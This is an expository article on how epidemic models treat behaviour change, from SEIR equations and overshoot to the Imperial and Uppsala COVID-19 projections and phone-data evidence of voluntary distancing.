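# Behaviour change in epidemic models: agent-based simulation, feedback and COVID-19 forecasts

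## How epidemic models turn contacts into forecasts

An epidemic model is a set of equations, or a computer simulation, that describes how an infection spreads through a population. Health agencies use such models to estimate how many people will fall ill, how many hospital beds they will need and how far a measure such as closing schools would change those numbers. Nearly all these models depend on how often people meet, which changes during an epidemic. People tend to cut back their contacts when they see cases or deaths rise, and to resume them when the numbers fall. Modellers can build that response into a model, supply it as an outside input or leave it out, and the choice can greatly change the model's projections.

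### The SEIR model

The usual starting point goes back to 1927, when W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published a general theory of epidemics in which a person's infectiousness could vary with the time since infection. As Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, show, a very large family of compartmental models falls out of that theory as special cases. A compartmental model keeps no record of individuals, only of how many people are in each state. The SEIR model has four states: susceptible (able to catch the infection), exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered and immune, or dead). If S, E, I and R stand for the share of the population in each state, these are their daily rates of change:

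dS/dt = −βSI

dE/dt = βSI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The exposed stage lasts 1/σ days on average and the infectious stage 1/γ days. Both are mostly a matter of biology. Contacts come in through β, the transmission rate, which is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the infection. Suppose that people have 10 contacts a day and that 4.8% of contacts between an infectious and a susceptible person pass on the virus. Then β is 0.48 per day. If the infectious stage lasts five days, one case in a wholly susceptible population infects 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 others. That number, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number, R0. (The R for "removed" has nothing to do with it.)

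D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour*, trace the term βSI to statistical physics. In this analogy, people collide at random like gas particles, infection works like a chemical reaction, and the contact rate and transmission probability are treated as physical constants. These assumptions are reasonable for gas particles, but people read the news and can change their behaviour in response.

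Once an epidemic is under way, the effective reproduction number, Rt, measures transmission as the average number of people one case infects at time t. In the SEIR model it equals β(t)S(t)/γ. It can fall because S falls, as people become immune, or because β falls, as people avoid one another or wear masks. A chart of Rt does not distinguish these causes, but immunity lasts for a while, whereas people may soon stop being cautious.

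### Threshold, final size and overshoot

If contacts never change, Rt is R0 × S, and it drops below 1 when S drops below 1/R0. The share of the population immune at that point, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold. For R0 = 2.4, the threshold is 58%. If everyone instead cut their contacts by the same 58%, from ten a day to about four, Rt would fall to 1 with nobody immune.

The equations also fix how many people the epidemic reaches in the end, its final size. Call that share A. Each infected person was infectious for 1/γ days on average, so the total risk bearing down on any one person over the whole epidemic adds up to βA/γ, which is R0 × A. The chance of escaping a risk that adds up to R0 × A is exp(−R0 × A). But the share who escape is also 1 − A, and so

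A = 1 − exp(−R0 × A).

Algebra can't isolate A in this equation, but we can approximate it by guessing a value and repeatedly substituting the result back in. With R0 = 2.4, a guess of 50% on the right-hand side gives 70% on the left; 70% gives 81%, then 86%, then 87%, settling at about 88%. Diekmann and colleagues point out that the final size depends only on R0. A longer exposed stage slows the epidemic but doesn't reduce the total number of people infected.

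With R0 = 2.4, the herd immunity threshold is reached once 58% of the population has been infected, but 88% eventually catch the disease. Epidemiologists call the difference the overshoot. It occurs because about 22% of the population in the model is still exposed or infectious when the threshold is crossed. From then on, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but the infections continue. If those people infect 0.9 others each, and the next group 0.8 each, every round is smaller than the last, but together the rounds add many cases.

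| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size | Overshoot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 37% | 17 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% | 30 |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 23 |

*Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proved that the overshoot cannot exceed 29.8% of the population, a maximum it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. The SIR model is SEIR without the exposed stage, and both have the same final-size equation. At higher values of R0, most of the population has already been infected before the peak, so fewer people remain to be infected afterwards. An R0 of 2.4, a common early estimate for COVID-19, is close to the value that produces the largest overshoot.

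All of this assumes that when more than a fifth of a city is infected at once, everyone else still has ten contacts a day. If contacts fell as infections rose, Rt would reach 1 earlier, with fewer people infected at the time, and Diekmann and colleagues expect the overshoot to shrink.

Few real epidemics have run with little interference. Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, which they treated as practically unmitigated. From an R0 of about 2.3 they predicted an overshoot of 29%, close to the 30% estimated from antibody data. Other predictions fit the same data less well. Only 36% of the city had been infected when Rt first reached 1, whereas an R0 of 2.3 implies a threshold of 57%. About 66% had been infected by mid-August, whereas the final-size equation gives 86%. Something besides immunity in a uniformly mixing population seems to have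 slowed the virus early. Changed behaviour is an obvious possible explanation, but so are the city's limited official measures, uneven contacts between groups, and errors in the antibody estimates. The infection curve alone is not enough to distinguish among them.

Models convert infections into deaths using the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. This rate is lower than the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases when many infections go untested. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used 0.9% for Great Britain, an average over rates from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people aged 80 and over. If an epidemic eventually infects 88% of the population, a rate of 0.9% means about 7,900 deaths per million inhabitants.

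### What an agent-based model adds

An agent-based model, also called an individual-based model or microsimulation, tracks each person separately and can represent families and schools, which the SEIR equations leave out. The modeller first builds a synthetic population. Census tables supply ages and household sizes, and data on class sizes, workplaces and commuting distances help to decide where each simulated person spends the day. The people are invented, but as a group their ages, homes and journeys roughly match those of the real population.

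The program then moves through time in small steps. At each step it calculates every susceptible person's risk of catching the infection from infectious people in the same home, classroom, workplace or neighbourhood, and draws a random number to determine whether they do. More random draws determine how long the illness lasts and whether the person is hospitalised or dies. Two runs from the same starting point therefore give different results, and in some the first case infects nobody and the outbreak ends, which the SEIR equations cannot reproduce.

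The extra detail is useful for questions about particular places, because a modeller can close the schools and leave the offices open, or quarantine only the households that have a case. It can also change the totals. With an R0 of 2.4 and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population became infected in Ferguson and colleagues' simulation, compared with 88% under the simple formula, plausibly in part because someone who is infectious at home soon runs out of relatives to infect. Verelst, Willem and Beutels (2016), in *Behavioural change models for infectious disease transmission*, list heavy computation, a greater risk of coding errors and a possible loss of transparency as drawbacks.

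What the detail does not do, by itself, is make anyone react. A simulated office worker will commute on the day that deaths peak exactly as on the day the virus arrived, unless a programmer has written a rule that keeps the worker at home. Contacts in such a model vary from person to person and from place to place, which is easily mistaken for contacts that respond to danger. Meanwhile a model with four equations can have a response to danger if the modeller replaces the constant β with a formula. In practice that is where most of the work has gone. D’Agnese and colleagues reviewed 128 published COVID-19 models in which behaviour responded to the epidemic, and only five of them were agent-based; about 80% used ordinary differential equations like those above. (Their review left out models without such a response, so it does not show how many agent-based models lacked one.)

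### Constant, exogenous and endogenous behaviour

Modellers have treated behaviour in three ways, and the names for them recur throughout the literature.

With constant behaviour, β stays the same throughout the epidemic. With exogenous behaviour, β changes because of inputs from outside the model. A modeller may assume that a lockdown reduces contacts by 70%, which in the running example takes Rt from 2.4 to 0.72, or may multiply β each day by a measure of people's movement from mobile-phone records. With endogenous behaviour, also called behavioural feedback, the model computes β from its own cases or deaths. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) describes a loop in which rising deaths lead people to perceive more risk and take precautions, which reduces transmission. Deaths then fall, people perceive less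 risk, and they relax their precautions.

To see how the three differ, suppose a modeller reruns an epidemic with a virus that is twice as deadly but no more contagious. With constant behaviour, the same people catch it and twice as many die. Exogenous behaviour gives the same result, because the model still uses mobility data that reflects how people reacted to the milder virus. With endogenous behaviour, the extra deaths frighten people into reducing their contacts sooner or further, so fewer people catch the virus and deaths rise but do not double.

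Treating behaviour as exogenous is still useful. Mobility records reflect much of what changed people's movements, including government orders and public holidays, and modellers can use them without a theory of how fear affects behaviour. D'Agnese and colleagues acknowledge that this approach, the more common one during the pandemic, made timely evaluation of policies possible. It is weaker for forecasting because mobility records cover only the past, so modellers have to assume next month's contacts to forecast next month's deaths.

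As Verelst and colleagues observe, leaving behaviour out of a model amounts to assuming that perceived risk has no effect on what people do. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 models and found a behavioural component in only about half, even counting responses to government orders as well as voluntary ones. Some of the omissions are easy to defend, since 44 of the 105 were statistical models, which identify patterns in data without representing transmission.

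How much an omission matters depends on what the model is for. A forecast states what will probably happen, while a scenario states what would happen if certain assumptions held, whether or not the modeller believes them. Ferguson and colleagues described a scenario when they projected an epidemic in the "(unlikely) absence" of controls and of spontaneous changes in behaviour. A death toll lower than projected does not refute a scenario whose assumptions never came true.

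That defence has limits. A scenario in which nobody reacts is a poor baseline for judging policy, because some of the difference between its death toll and the real one is due to people who would have stayed at home without being told to. The defence does not apply to forecasts at all. Deaths over the next two months depend on contacts during much of that time, so forecasting deaths also requires forecasting contacts. A model with a constant β assumes that people will not change their behaviour, even if its builder did not intend that as a forecast.

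### Feedback models before COVID-19

Breban and Vardavas (2026) recount in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* that, for most of the twentieth century, modellers represented behaviour by fixed parameters, such as a constant transmission rate, or took it to be hidden inside other parameters. *A generalization of the Kermack-McKendrick deterministic epidemic model* (Capasso and Serio, 1978) was an early exception. According to Xiao and Ruan (2007), Capasso and Serio had studied a cholera epidemic in Bari, Italy, in 1973. They replaced βI, the risk that a susceptible person faces, with a term of the form kI/(1 + aI). While few people are infectious, the denominator is close to 1 and the risk grows nearly in proportion to I. As I increases, the risk levels off towards k/a.

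D’Agnese and colleagues interpret this as a psychological response to the perceived size of the threat. But crowding can produce a similar curve, because one more infectious person adds little risk for someone already surrounded by them. The formula was therefore compatible from the start with people changing their behaviour out of fear or not changing it at all.

The HIV/AIDS epidemic prompted the first group of models with behaviour change, and the 2009 influenza pandemic prompted a larger one. Verelst and colleagues found 178 studies from 2010 to 2015, and the yearly count rose from 18 to 38. Only 15% of the studies used any real-life data to set parameters or check results. This figure includes studies that had data only on the disease, so the share that tested the behavioural part against evidence was at most 15% and probably lower. Suitable data were so scarce that one group used the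 time people spent watching television at home as a stand-in for social distancing.

The use of data improved somewhat with COVID-19. Of the 128 models that D'Agnese and colleagues reviewed, 79 used data of some kind. But modellers rarely took their behavioural parameters from observations of behaviour. They mostly adjusted these parameters until the model reproduced the recorded cases or deaths, so they had to estimate both how contagious the virus was and how strongly people had reacted to it from a single curve.

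## What agent-based models predicted when behaviour was fixed

Two agent-based projections from the spring of 2020 modelled in great detail where people meet but included very little about how they react to danger. Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published the first, known as Report 9, on 16 March. It covered Great Britain and the United States, and it helped move the British government from slowing the epidemic to suppressing it. A month later, a group led from Uppsala University posted a projection for Sweden built on the same framework. The Swedish projection was about twenty times too high.

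### The people in Report 9

The Imperial team adapted a simulation it had built in the mid-2000s to plan for pandemic influenza. In the model, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces together, and a third through chance contacts in the community, where distance affects who meets whom. This pattern agrees with surveys of social mixing. The model also kept the influenza version's assumption that contacts per head are twice as high in schools as elsewhere, because that figure reproduced how many children caught influenza in earlier pandemics.

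For the new virus, the team took an R0 of 2.4 from the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. In the model, symptoms appear an average of 5.1 days after infection. Infectiousness varies so widely that a few people infect many others and most infect hardly anyone. Of those infected, 4.4% go to hospital; 30% of hospital patients need critical care, and half of those die. To start the epidemic, the team added infections from early January, doubling the number every five days, and scaled them until the simulated deaths matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. Few people in either country had died by then, so the estimate of the epidemic's starting size was based on very little data.

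### Behaviour as a list of measures

Behaviour enters this model as policy. Ferguson and colleagues defined five measures and attached percentages to each.

| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of people with symptoms, 7 days | Outside the home −75%; at home unchanged | 70% |
| Quarantine of their households, 14 days | Community −75%; at home doubled | 50% of households |
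| Distancing by people over 70 | Workplace −50%; home +25%; other −75% | 75% |
| Distancing by everyone | Workplace −25%; community −75%; home +25%; school unchanged | All households |
| Closing all schools and 75% of universities | Home +50% for students' families; community +25% | Not applicable |

Isolation shows how the percentages combine. The team assumed that two-thirds of infected people have symptoms clear enough to act on. If 70% of those with such symptoms comply and cut their outside contacts by 75%, isolation removes about 35% of the contacts that infected people would have had outside the home that week (0.67 × 0.70 × 0.75). It does not prevent infections passed on before symptoms begin.

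The 75% cut in contacts from distancing by everyone applies only to contacts in the community. If schools and workplaces contribute equally to their shared third of transmission, then out of every 100 infections, the 33 at home become 42, the 17 at work become about 12, the 33 in the community become 8, and the 17 at school stay the same. The total falls to 79, which lowers R from 2.4 to 1.9. This estimate is rough, but it helps explain why the team found that it needed at least three measures at once to bring R close to 1.

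Isolation and household quarantine begin the day after symptoms appear. The government starts the other measures when the number of confirmed COVID-19 patients in intensive care reaches a trigger. Ferguson and colleagues used triggers ranging from 100 to 3,000 patients in their runs of mitigation, a policy meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it. In those runs, the measures lasted three months, or four for the over-70s.

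People in the model change their behaviour only in the ways listed, and compliance stays the same however many people die. When a measure ends, people immediately return to their earlier contacts. Ferguson and colleagues thought "significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" highly likely even without government orders, and warned that the effect of many measures would depend critically on how people responded, but they did not adjust the percentages to reflect this. One of the team, Steven Riley, wrote about spontaneous behaviour change in a separate paper that month.

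### Deaths with and without the measures

With no measures and no change in behaviour, the simulated epidemic infects 81% of the population and kills about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Deaths peak after roughly three months. On the worst day, about 180,000 people in Great Britain need an intensive-care bed, and about 5,000 beds are available. The death totals exclude any extra deaths that the bed shortage would cause.

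The mitigation runs gave these reductions for Great Britain, with an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 100 intensive-care cases:

| Measures in force | Cut in peak demand for intensive care | Cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| School and university closure | 14% | 2% |
| Isolation of cases | 33% | 17% |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 53% | 31% |
| The same, plus distancing by everyone | 33% | 13% |
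| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by over-70s | 67% | 49% |
| The same, plus school and university closure | 69% | 29% |

The package of measures that saves the most lives would halve deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and between 1.1 and 1.2 million in the United States. Patients would still need eight times as many intensive-care beds as either country could provide. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means holding R below 1 until a vaccine arrives.

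Surprisingly, the table shows that adding school closures to the best package increases deaths, as does extending distancing from the over-70s to everyone. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the simulation to find out why. The extra measures suppress the first wave so well that most people are still susceptible when the measures end. In the run with school closures, a second wave then spreads among younger people, and a third, deadlier wave follows when the over-70s stop distancing.

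The result follows from the model's assumptions, one of which is that a country returns to normal on a fixed date after a first wave and stays there while a second wave builds. Rice and colleagues doubted this, and expected a mixture of compulsory and voluntary precautions to keep R near 1 and slow the second wave's growth. If so, the extra deaths attributed to closing schools are partly a result of the model leaving out any reaction to the second wave.

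Report 9 contains one feedback loop, through government policy. In the suppression runs, general distancing and school closure switch on when weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold and switch off when they fall to a quarter of it, so contacts depend on the course of the epidemic. With an R0 of 2.4 and four measures in use (all but the separate rule for over-70s), total deaths over two years come to 8,700 if the threshold is 60 cases a week and 39,000 if it is 400. Distancing is in force for 71% to 78% of the time. Even with the higher threshold, deaths are more than 90% below the 510,000 of the unmitigated run. The model left out voluntary responses to the same case numbers, which would also have changed the unmitigated run a great deal.

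### The projection for Sweden

In the spring of 2020, Sweden closed high schools and universities, advised people over 70 to keep their distance and asked anyone with symptoms to stay at home, but it did not lock down. *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner, Willem and colleagues, 2020), posted on 15 April, simulated all 10.09 million residents under that policy.

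They adapted Imperial's framework, but the forecast was not Imperial's. *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, a hostile account in The Daily Economy, reports that the Imperial team used a simpler model to project up to 90,157 deaths in Sweden in an unmitigated epidemic.

Gardner and colleagues expressed the policy as percentages, as Report 9 did. Students aged 15 to 22 stop attending classes but see more of their families and neighbours. People over 70 cut their workplace and community contacts by 75%. Of those with symptoms, 90% stay away from work and reduce their community contacts by 75%. A healthy 40-year-old behaves exactly as before the pandemic, even though the team included Willem, who had co-written the 2016 review of behavioural models with Verelst and Beutels.

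The group modelled two speeds of transmission. Infections doubled every three days in the faster version, as pan-European data suggested, and every five days in the slower one, to match the growth in Swedish deaths between 21 March and 6 April. Half of the susceptible population had caught the virus within 30 days of 21 March in the faster version and within 37 days in the slower one.

| | Projected under Swedish policy | Recorded |
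|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 96,000 by 1 July (95% interval 52,000 to 183,000) | Fewer than 5,000 by 18 June |
| Peak number in intensive care | At least 20,000, in the first half of May | 558, at the end of April |

The recorded deaths come from Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, and the intensive-care peak from The Local's *More Covid-19 patients in intensive care than during Sweden's second wave* (2021). Gardner and colleagues had expected demand to exceed the pre-pandemic number of intensive-care beds more than 40 times over. Adiga and colleagues report that at least 20% of capacity, which Sweden had by then expanded, stood empty at the peak. (One summary passage in the Uppsala paper gives 96,000 as the toll without any mitigation and credits Swedish policy with a reduction of about 15%, which would mean some 82,000 deaths. The abstract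 and the discussion both give 96,000 for the policy itself.)

Even the lower end of the interval is ten times the recorded toll. The interval reflects uncertainty in the infection fatality rates, which the group took from Chinese data, but not in how many people Swedes would meet in April, which the group treated as known.

Even the strictest policy that the group tested, with schools and non-essential businesses closed and 90% of people distancing, cut simulated deaths only about threefold, to around 32,000. That is several times what Sweden recorded without such a policy. Part of the reason is that the simulated lockdown begins on 10 April, 20 days into the run. In 20 days, infections grow about a hundredfold if they double every three days, and sixteenfold if they double every five. If Swedes began to keep their distance in March, each contact they avoided then prevented far more later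 infections than one avoided after 10 April.

*COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* used a model that divided the population into compartments by age and municipality instead of simulating individual agents, and it had a similar problem. According to Adiga and colleagues, it projected about 40,000 deaths under strategies based only on social distancing and between 5,000 and 8,000 under stricter isolation. The actual death toll was much closer to the second range, though Sweden had not ordered isolation on that scale.

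### Voluntary distancing as the explanation

Two members of the Uppsala group, Lynn Kamerlin and Peter Kasson, followed up in July with *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020). They again simulated individual Swedes, this time over 160 days, tried several values for the uncertain parameters, and compared the runs with Swedish data for April. The runs in which large parts of the population isolated themselves without an order came closest to recorded deaths. Kamerlin and Kasson concluded that mild rules combined with voluntary precautions had achieved about as much as strict rules imposed late.

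They did not present this as a success for Swedish policy. Barney (2020), in *Lack of COVID-19 Lockdown Increased Deaths in Sweden, Analysis Concludes*, reports death rates on 15 May of 35 per 100,000 people in Sweden, 9.3 in Denmark, 5.2 in Finland and 4.7 in Norway.

Adding voluntary isolation to the model closed only part of the gap between predicted and actual demand for intensive care. Barney reports that it lowered the predicted need from 40 times the pre-pandemic number of beds to five times. Sweden had 5.8 intensive-care beds per 100,000 people before the pandemic, or about 585 in all, so the improved model still predicted a need for some 2,900 beds. The actual peak was 558 patients. Kamerlin and Kasson attributed the rest of the gap to hospitals. Older patients with COVID-19 were more likely to die than to enter intensive care, which suggested to them that doctors had weighed a patient's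 chances before offering a bed. They may well be right, but they added this explanation after voluntary isolation had failed to account for the whole gap.

Some evidence for voluntary distancing doesn't depend on the model. Google's location data, analysed in *The unseen toll*, show that Swedes spent much less time at their workplaces from March to June, though the drop was smaller than in comparable countries. Kamerlin, quoted in Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020), said that studies of movement suggested that at least a third of the population had reduced its exposure.

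If a third of people withdrew completely and everyone else lost only their contacts with that third, each remaining person would keep two-thirds of their contacts, and an R of 2.4 would fall to 1.6. The epidemic would still grow, and stopping that growth would take official measures or more withdrawal than the minimum Kamerlin gave. The movement data are therefore better evidence that withdrawal reduced transmission than that it reduced it by as much as the explanation requires.

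"Voluntary" changes in behaviour can also have different causes. Swedish authorities urged people to take personal responsibility, and many worked from home where they could. A person who stays in because an official recommends it is responding at least partly to the advice rather than to the death count. Contacts that dropped once in March and then stayed level would fit April's deaths about as well as contacts that rose and fell with the danger. The Swedish gap is therefore evidence that people met less than the model assumed, but much weaker evidence for feedback.

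### Other causes of the same gap

Kamerlin and Kasson inferred much of the behaviour from the model's failure to match the data, so any other error in the model could have been mistaken for behaviour. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, varied four uncertain features of the virus and the disease in their own simulation. Several very different combinations produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but the number of people infected or immune differed greatly between them. A match with recorded deaths is therefore weak evidence that a model's assumptions are true.

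For Sweden, an error in the infection fatality rate alone could account for the difference between 96,000 deaths and 5,000 only if the true rate were about a nineteenth of the one in the model. The projection's interval already allows for uncertainty about fatality, and its lower end is 52,000 deaths.

Wrong seeding is more plausible. Gardner and colleagues estimated the initial infections from intensive-care admissions. They assumed that 2.95% of cases go to hospital and 30% of those to intensive care, so each admission represented about 113 infections. If this was four times too many, the real epidemic was two doublings, or six to ten days, behind the simulated one. With fixed contacts, a delay moves the peak but barely changes the final toll.

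An error in R0 could have a larger effect, because a slow enough epidemic would have left most of its deaths until after 1 July. But the number of patients in Swedish intensive care had stopped rising by the end of April. In a model with fixed contacts, an epidemic declines only when enough people are immune, and the simple immunity threshold is a third of the population even for an R0 of 1.5. Adiga and colleagues describe the Swedish Public Health Agency's model, which estimated the share infected by 1 July at 19% in Stockholm and between 4% and 9% in three other regions. They warn that such estimates were hard to check, since some mild cases seemed to leave no antibodies. Unless the estimates were several times too low, something other than immunity was limiting transmission.

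That is a better argument for changed behaviour than the missing 91,000 deaths, because it depends less on the fatality rate and the seeding. It does not show how much behaviour changed, partly because that estimate depends on R0. If nobody is immune, bringing Rt down to 1 requires a 58% fall in transmission when R0 is 2.4 and a 71% fall when it is 3.5. Official measures, warmer weather and uneven mixing between groups could each explain some of the fall too.

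Researchers have examined Imperial's own simulation more closely than the Uppsala version. The Imperial team did not release the original program, but rebuilt it as public code called CovidSim with help from Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which do not affect a COVID-19 run. When 19 of the influential ones vary together over plausible ranges, the relative spread in predicted deaths is two to three times the average relative spread in the inputs. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for one suppression scenario. The average across the varied runs is nearly double that, and totals five or six times the Report 9 figure are possible but unlikely.

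Three of the inputs account for between half and two-thirds of the variation: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts in the community, and how soon people with symptoms isolate. The last two describe behaviour, and Report 9 gave each a single value, although nobody could have known either with much confidence in March 2020.

Even the wider range did not fit the deaths recorded in the United Kingdom. The model predicted too few deaths and too slow a start to the epidemic, the opposite of its error for Sweden. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim could match the real curve if the epidemic began earlier and R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than any value used in Report 9. They applied general distancing, isolation, quarantine and school closure from 23 March, kept Report 9's approach to behaviour, and did not need to model voluntary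 caution separately. If R0 in Sweden was also above 3, Swedes must have cut their contacts by more than a lower value would imply.

Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* described the modelling as "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". The rerun supports the claim about reproducibility. It is weaker evidence that the behavioural percentages were right, because Rice and colleagues chose R0 and the starting date after seeing the death figures, and they acknowledge that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data. British people may have started staying at home before 23 March, or followed the rules more fully than the table assumed. A higher R0 with more caution can produce much the same death curve as a lower R0 with less caution.

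### How far the scenario defence goes

In the spring of 2020, social media users compared Report 9's projection of 500,000 deaths with Neil Ferguson's later testimony that the British toll might stay below 20,000, and accused him of backing down. The American magazine National Review replied that both figures were in the paper. The larger was for a country that carried on as normal, and the figures below 20,000 were for one that locked down whenever necessary. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, judged it misleading to say that Ferguson had predicted half a million deaths.

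This defence is sound for the unmitigated run, because Ferguson and colleagues had called its conditions unlikely. Adiga and colleagues defend early models in general on similar grounds, arguing that the enormous death tolls described a worst case with no interventions. They concede that modellers could have said outright that this worst case would never occur.

It covers the mitigation runs less well. The figure of 250,000 deaths from those runs is also conditional, but Ferguson and colleagues used it to rule out a policy the British government was considering, so the run had to describe what would probably happen under that policy. The run assumes that people under 70 without a case in the household would go on mixing as usual while hospitals turned away seven in eight patients who needed intensive care. Many would surely have stayed at home, and fewer people would have caught the virus.

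I doubt that this overturns the report's conclusion.

With an eightfold shortage of beds, hospitals could still have failed if people had been much more careful, and the predicted death toll left out patients who would have died for lack of a bed. If fear had cut contacts enough to keep hospitals working, the country would have ended up close to suppression anyway, but later and after more deaths. Leaving out voluntary behaviour change does make the comparison between policies less precise, because a run in which people respond only to orders attributes every avoided contact to those orders. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem by listing spontaneous behaviour change among the reasons they could not say how long the measures would have to last.

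The Swedish projection is the hardest to defend as a scenario rather than a forecast. It described the policy then in force, used calendar dates and gave an interval. Gardner and colleagues wrote that about 96,000 deaths "can be expected" before 1 July if the approach continued, and that the model's predictive value would become much clearer within two weeks. Adiga and colleagues were sympathetic to worst-case scenarios, but they judged this projection as a forecast and called it "woefully off the mark". Gardner and colleagues had said in advance that a mismatch would reveal substantial errors in the reported data or in the world's understanding of the disease's biology, but they did not mention that Swedes might change their behaviour.

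## How much people changed their behaviour, and why

The Swedish death toll suggested that people had met less than the modellers assumed. Researchers also had more direct evidence of behaviour from phone location data, spending records and surveys of whom people had met. These sources leave little doubt that people changed their habits a great deal in the spring of 2020, and that many Americans did so before any law required it. It is harder to tell how much they would have changed without the laws. If a model doesn't account for voluntary change, its estimate of a government order's effect can include caution that began before the order.

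### What phones, bank cards and surveys record

Most of the evidence comes from phones. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used data from SafeGraph, an American company that gathered the locations of almost 45 million phone users and counted visits to individual shops and restaurants. Google published a daily index for many countries, comparing visits to each type of place with their normal level. Heinlein and De Domenico (2023), in *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic*, favour such data because phones continuously record what people do. Surveys often ask what people intend to do, which is an unreliable guide to their behaviour.

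Phone data measure movement, though, and contact can fall by more than movement does. If everyone halves their visits to a shop but still goes at the same time of day, each customer finds half as many others there on each visit, so encounters fall by three-quarters while the phone data show a fall of one half. Contact can also fall by less than movement. An office worker who stays at home with four relatives barely moves, but has longer and closer contact with those four than before.

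Contacts also differ in risk. Masks, open windows and meeting outdoors all lower the chance that a contact passes on the virus, but location data show none of them. Phone data therefore measure the contact rate only indirectly, and don't measure the other factor in β, the chance of transmission per contact. Heinlein and De Domenico note that mask-wearing spread only gradually, and that the relation between mobility and infection is not simple over longer periods.

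Bank records show what people paid for, and often how old they were. A payment at a hairdresser's is better evidence of close contact than a phone signal on the same street. But someone who shops half as often and buys twice as much each time looks unchanged in the bank's data, and an online order adds to spending without any contact.

Contact surveys come closest to what a model needs. In CoMix, which began in Britain and spread to other European countries, participants listed the people they had met the day before. Jarvis, van Zandvoort and colleagues reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 in a survey from the mid-2000s (*Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2020). A cut of that size would reduce an R of 2.4 to about 0.6. The survey began on 24 March 2020, the day after Boris Johnson announced the lockdown,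 so it cannot show how much of the fall had already happened. It also relies on people's memories, and on volunteers who may be more careful than most people.

### Neighbours under different rules

Comparing the date of a government order with the fall in people's movement will usually overstate the order's effect. A rising death toll frightens the public and pushes governments to act, so people become more cautious at about the same time as governments issue orders, even where neither causes the other.

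Goolsbee and Syverson showed how large the error can be, using visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses from 1 March to 16 May 2020. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April. In a simple comparison of weeks with and without a shelter-in-place order, the orders seemed to cut visits by about half.

They then compared only businesses in the same commuting zone, the area within which people travel to work, in the same week. Some zones include places that were under different rules. Illinois ordered its residents to stay at home on 20 March, while Wisconsin waited until the following week. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, but Davenport and Bettendorf, across the state line in Iowa, never were. People on both sides hear much the same news, so a difference between them should reflect the order. With this comparison,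 the estimated effect of an order shrank to a little over 7%.

The result held up well in Goolsbee and Syverson's checks. Before an order, visits had been falling at nearly the same rate on both sides of the boundary. The estimate was almost identical whether the neighbouring area acted later or never acted. Visits fell by 7.4% when an order began and rose by 6.8% when it ended. The effect drops to 5.6% after allowing for the extra trips people made in the week before an order. An update from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute puts the effect at 8.9% for a later period, compared with 7.7% for the spring.

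There were other signs that fear kept people away. Visits fell more at large, busy shops than at small, quiet ones in the same trade, and more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. If the effect of local deaths also held nationwide, the rise in deaths would account for a fall in visits of about 30%, half the total drop.

Together, local deaths and shelter-in-place orders explain some 37 of the 60 points. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute everything beyond the orders to individual choice, but the remainder must include decisions that affected both sides of a boundary alike, such as employers sending staff home, leagues cancelling matches, and state and national leaders declaring emergencies. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that shelter-in-place orders added little to what was already happening, but weaker evidence that everything else was voluntary.

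A small extra reduction in visits can still determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose that transmission is proportional to visits and that R starts at 2.4. With visits at 40% of normal, R is 0.96 and the epidemic shrinks. Without the 7.4% reduction from the order, visits would be at 43% of normal, R would be 1.04 and the epidemic would grow. Transmission does not follow visits this closely, but a few per cent can make the same difference wherever voluntary caution has already brought R close to 1.

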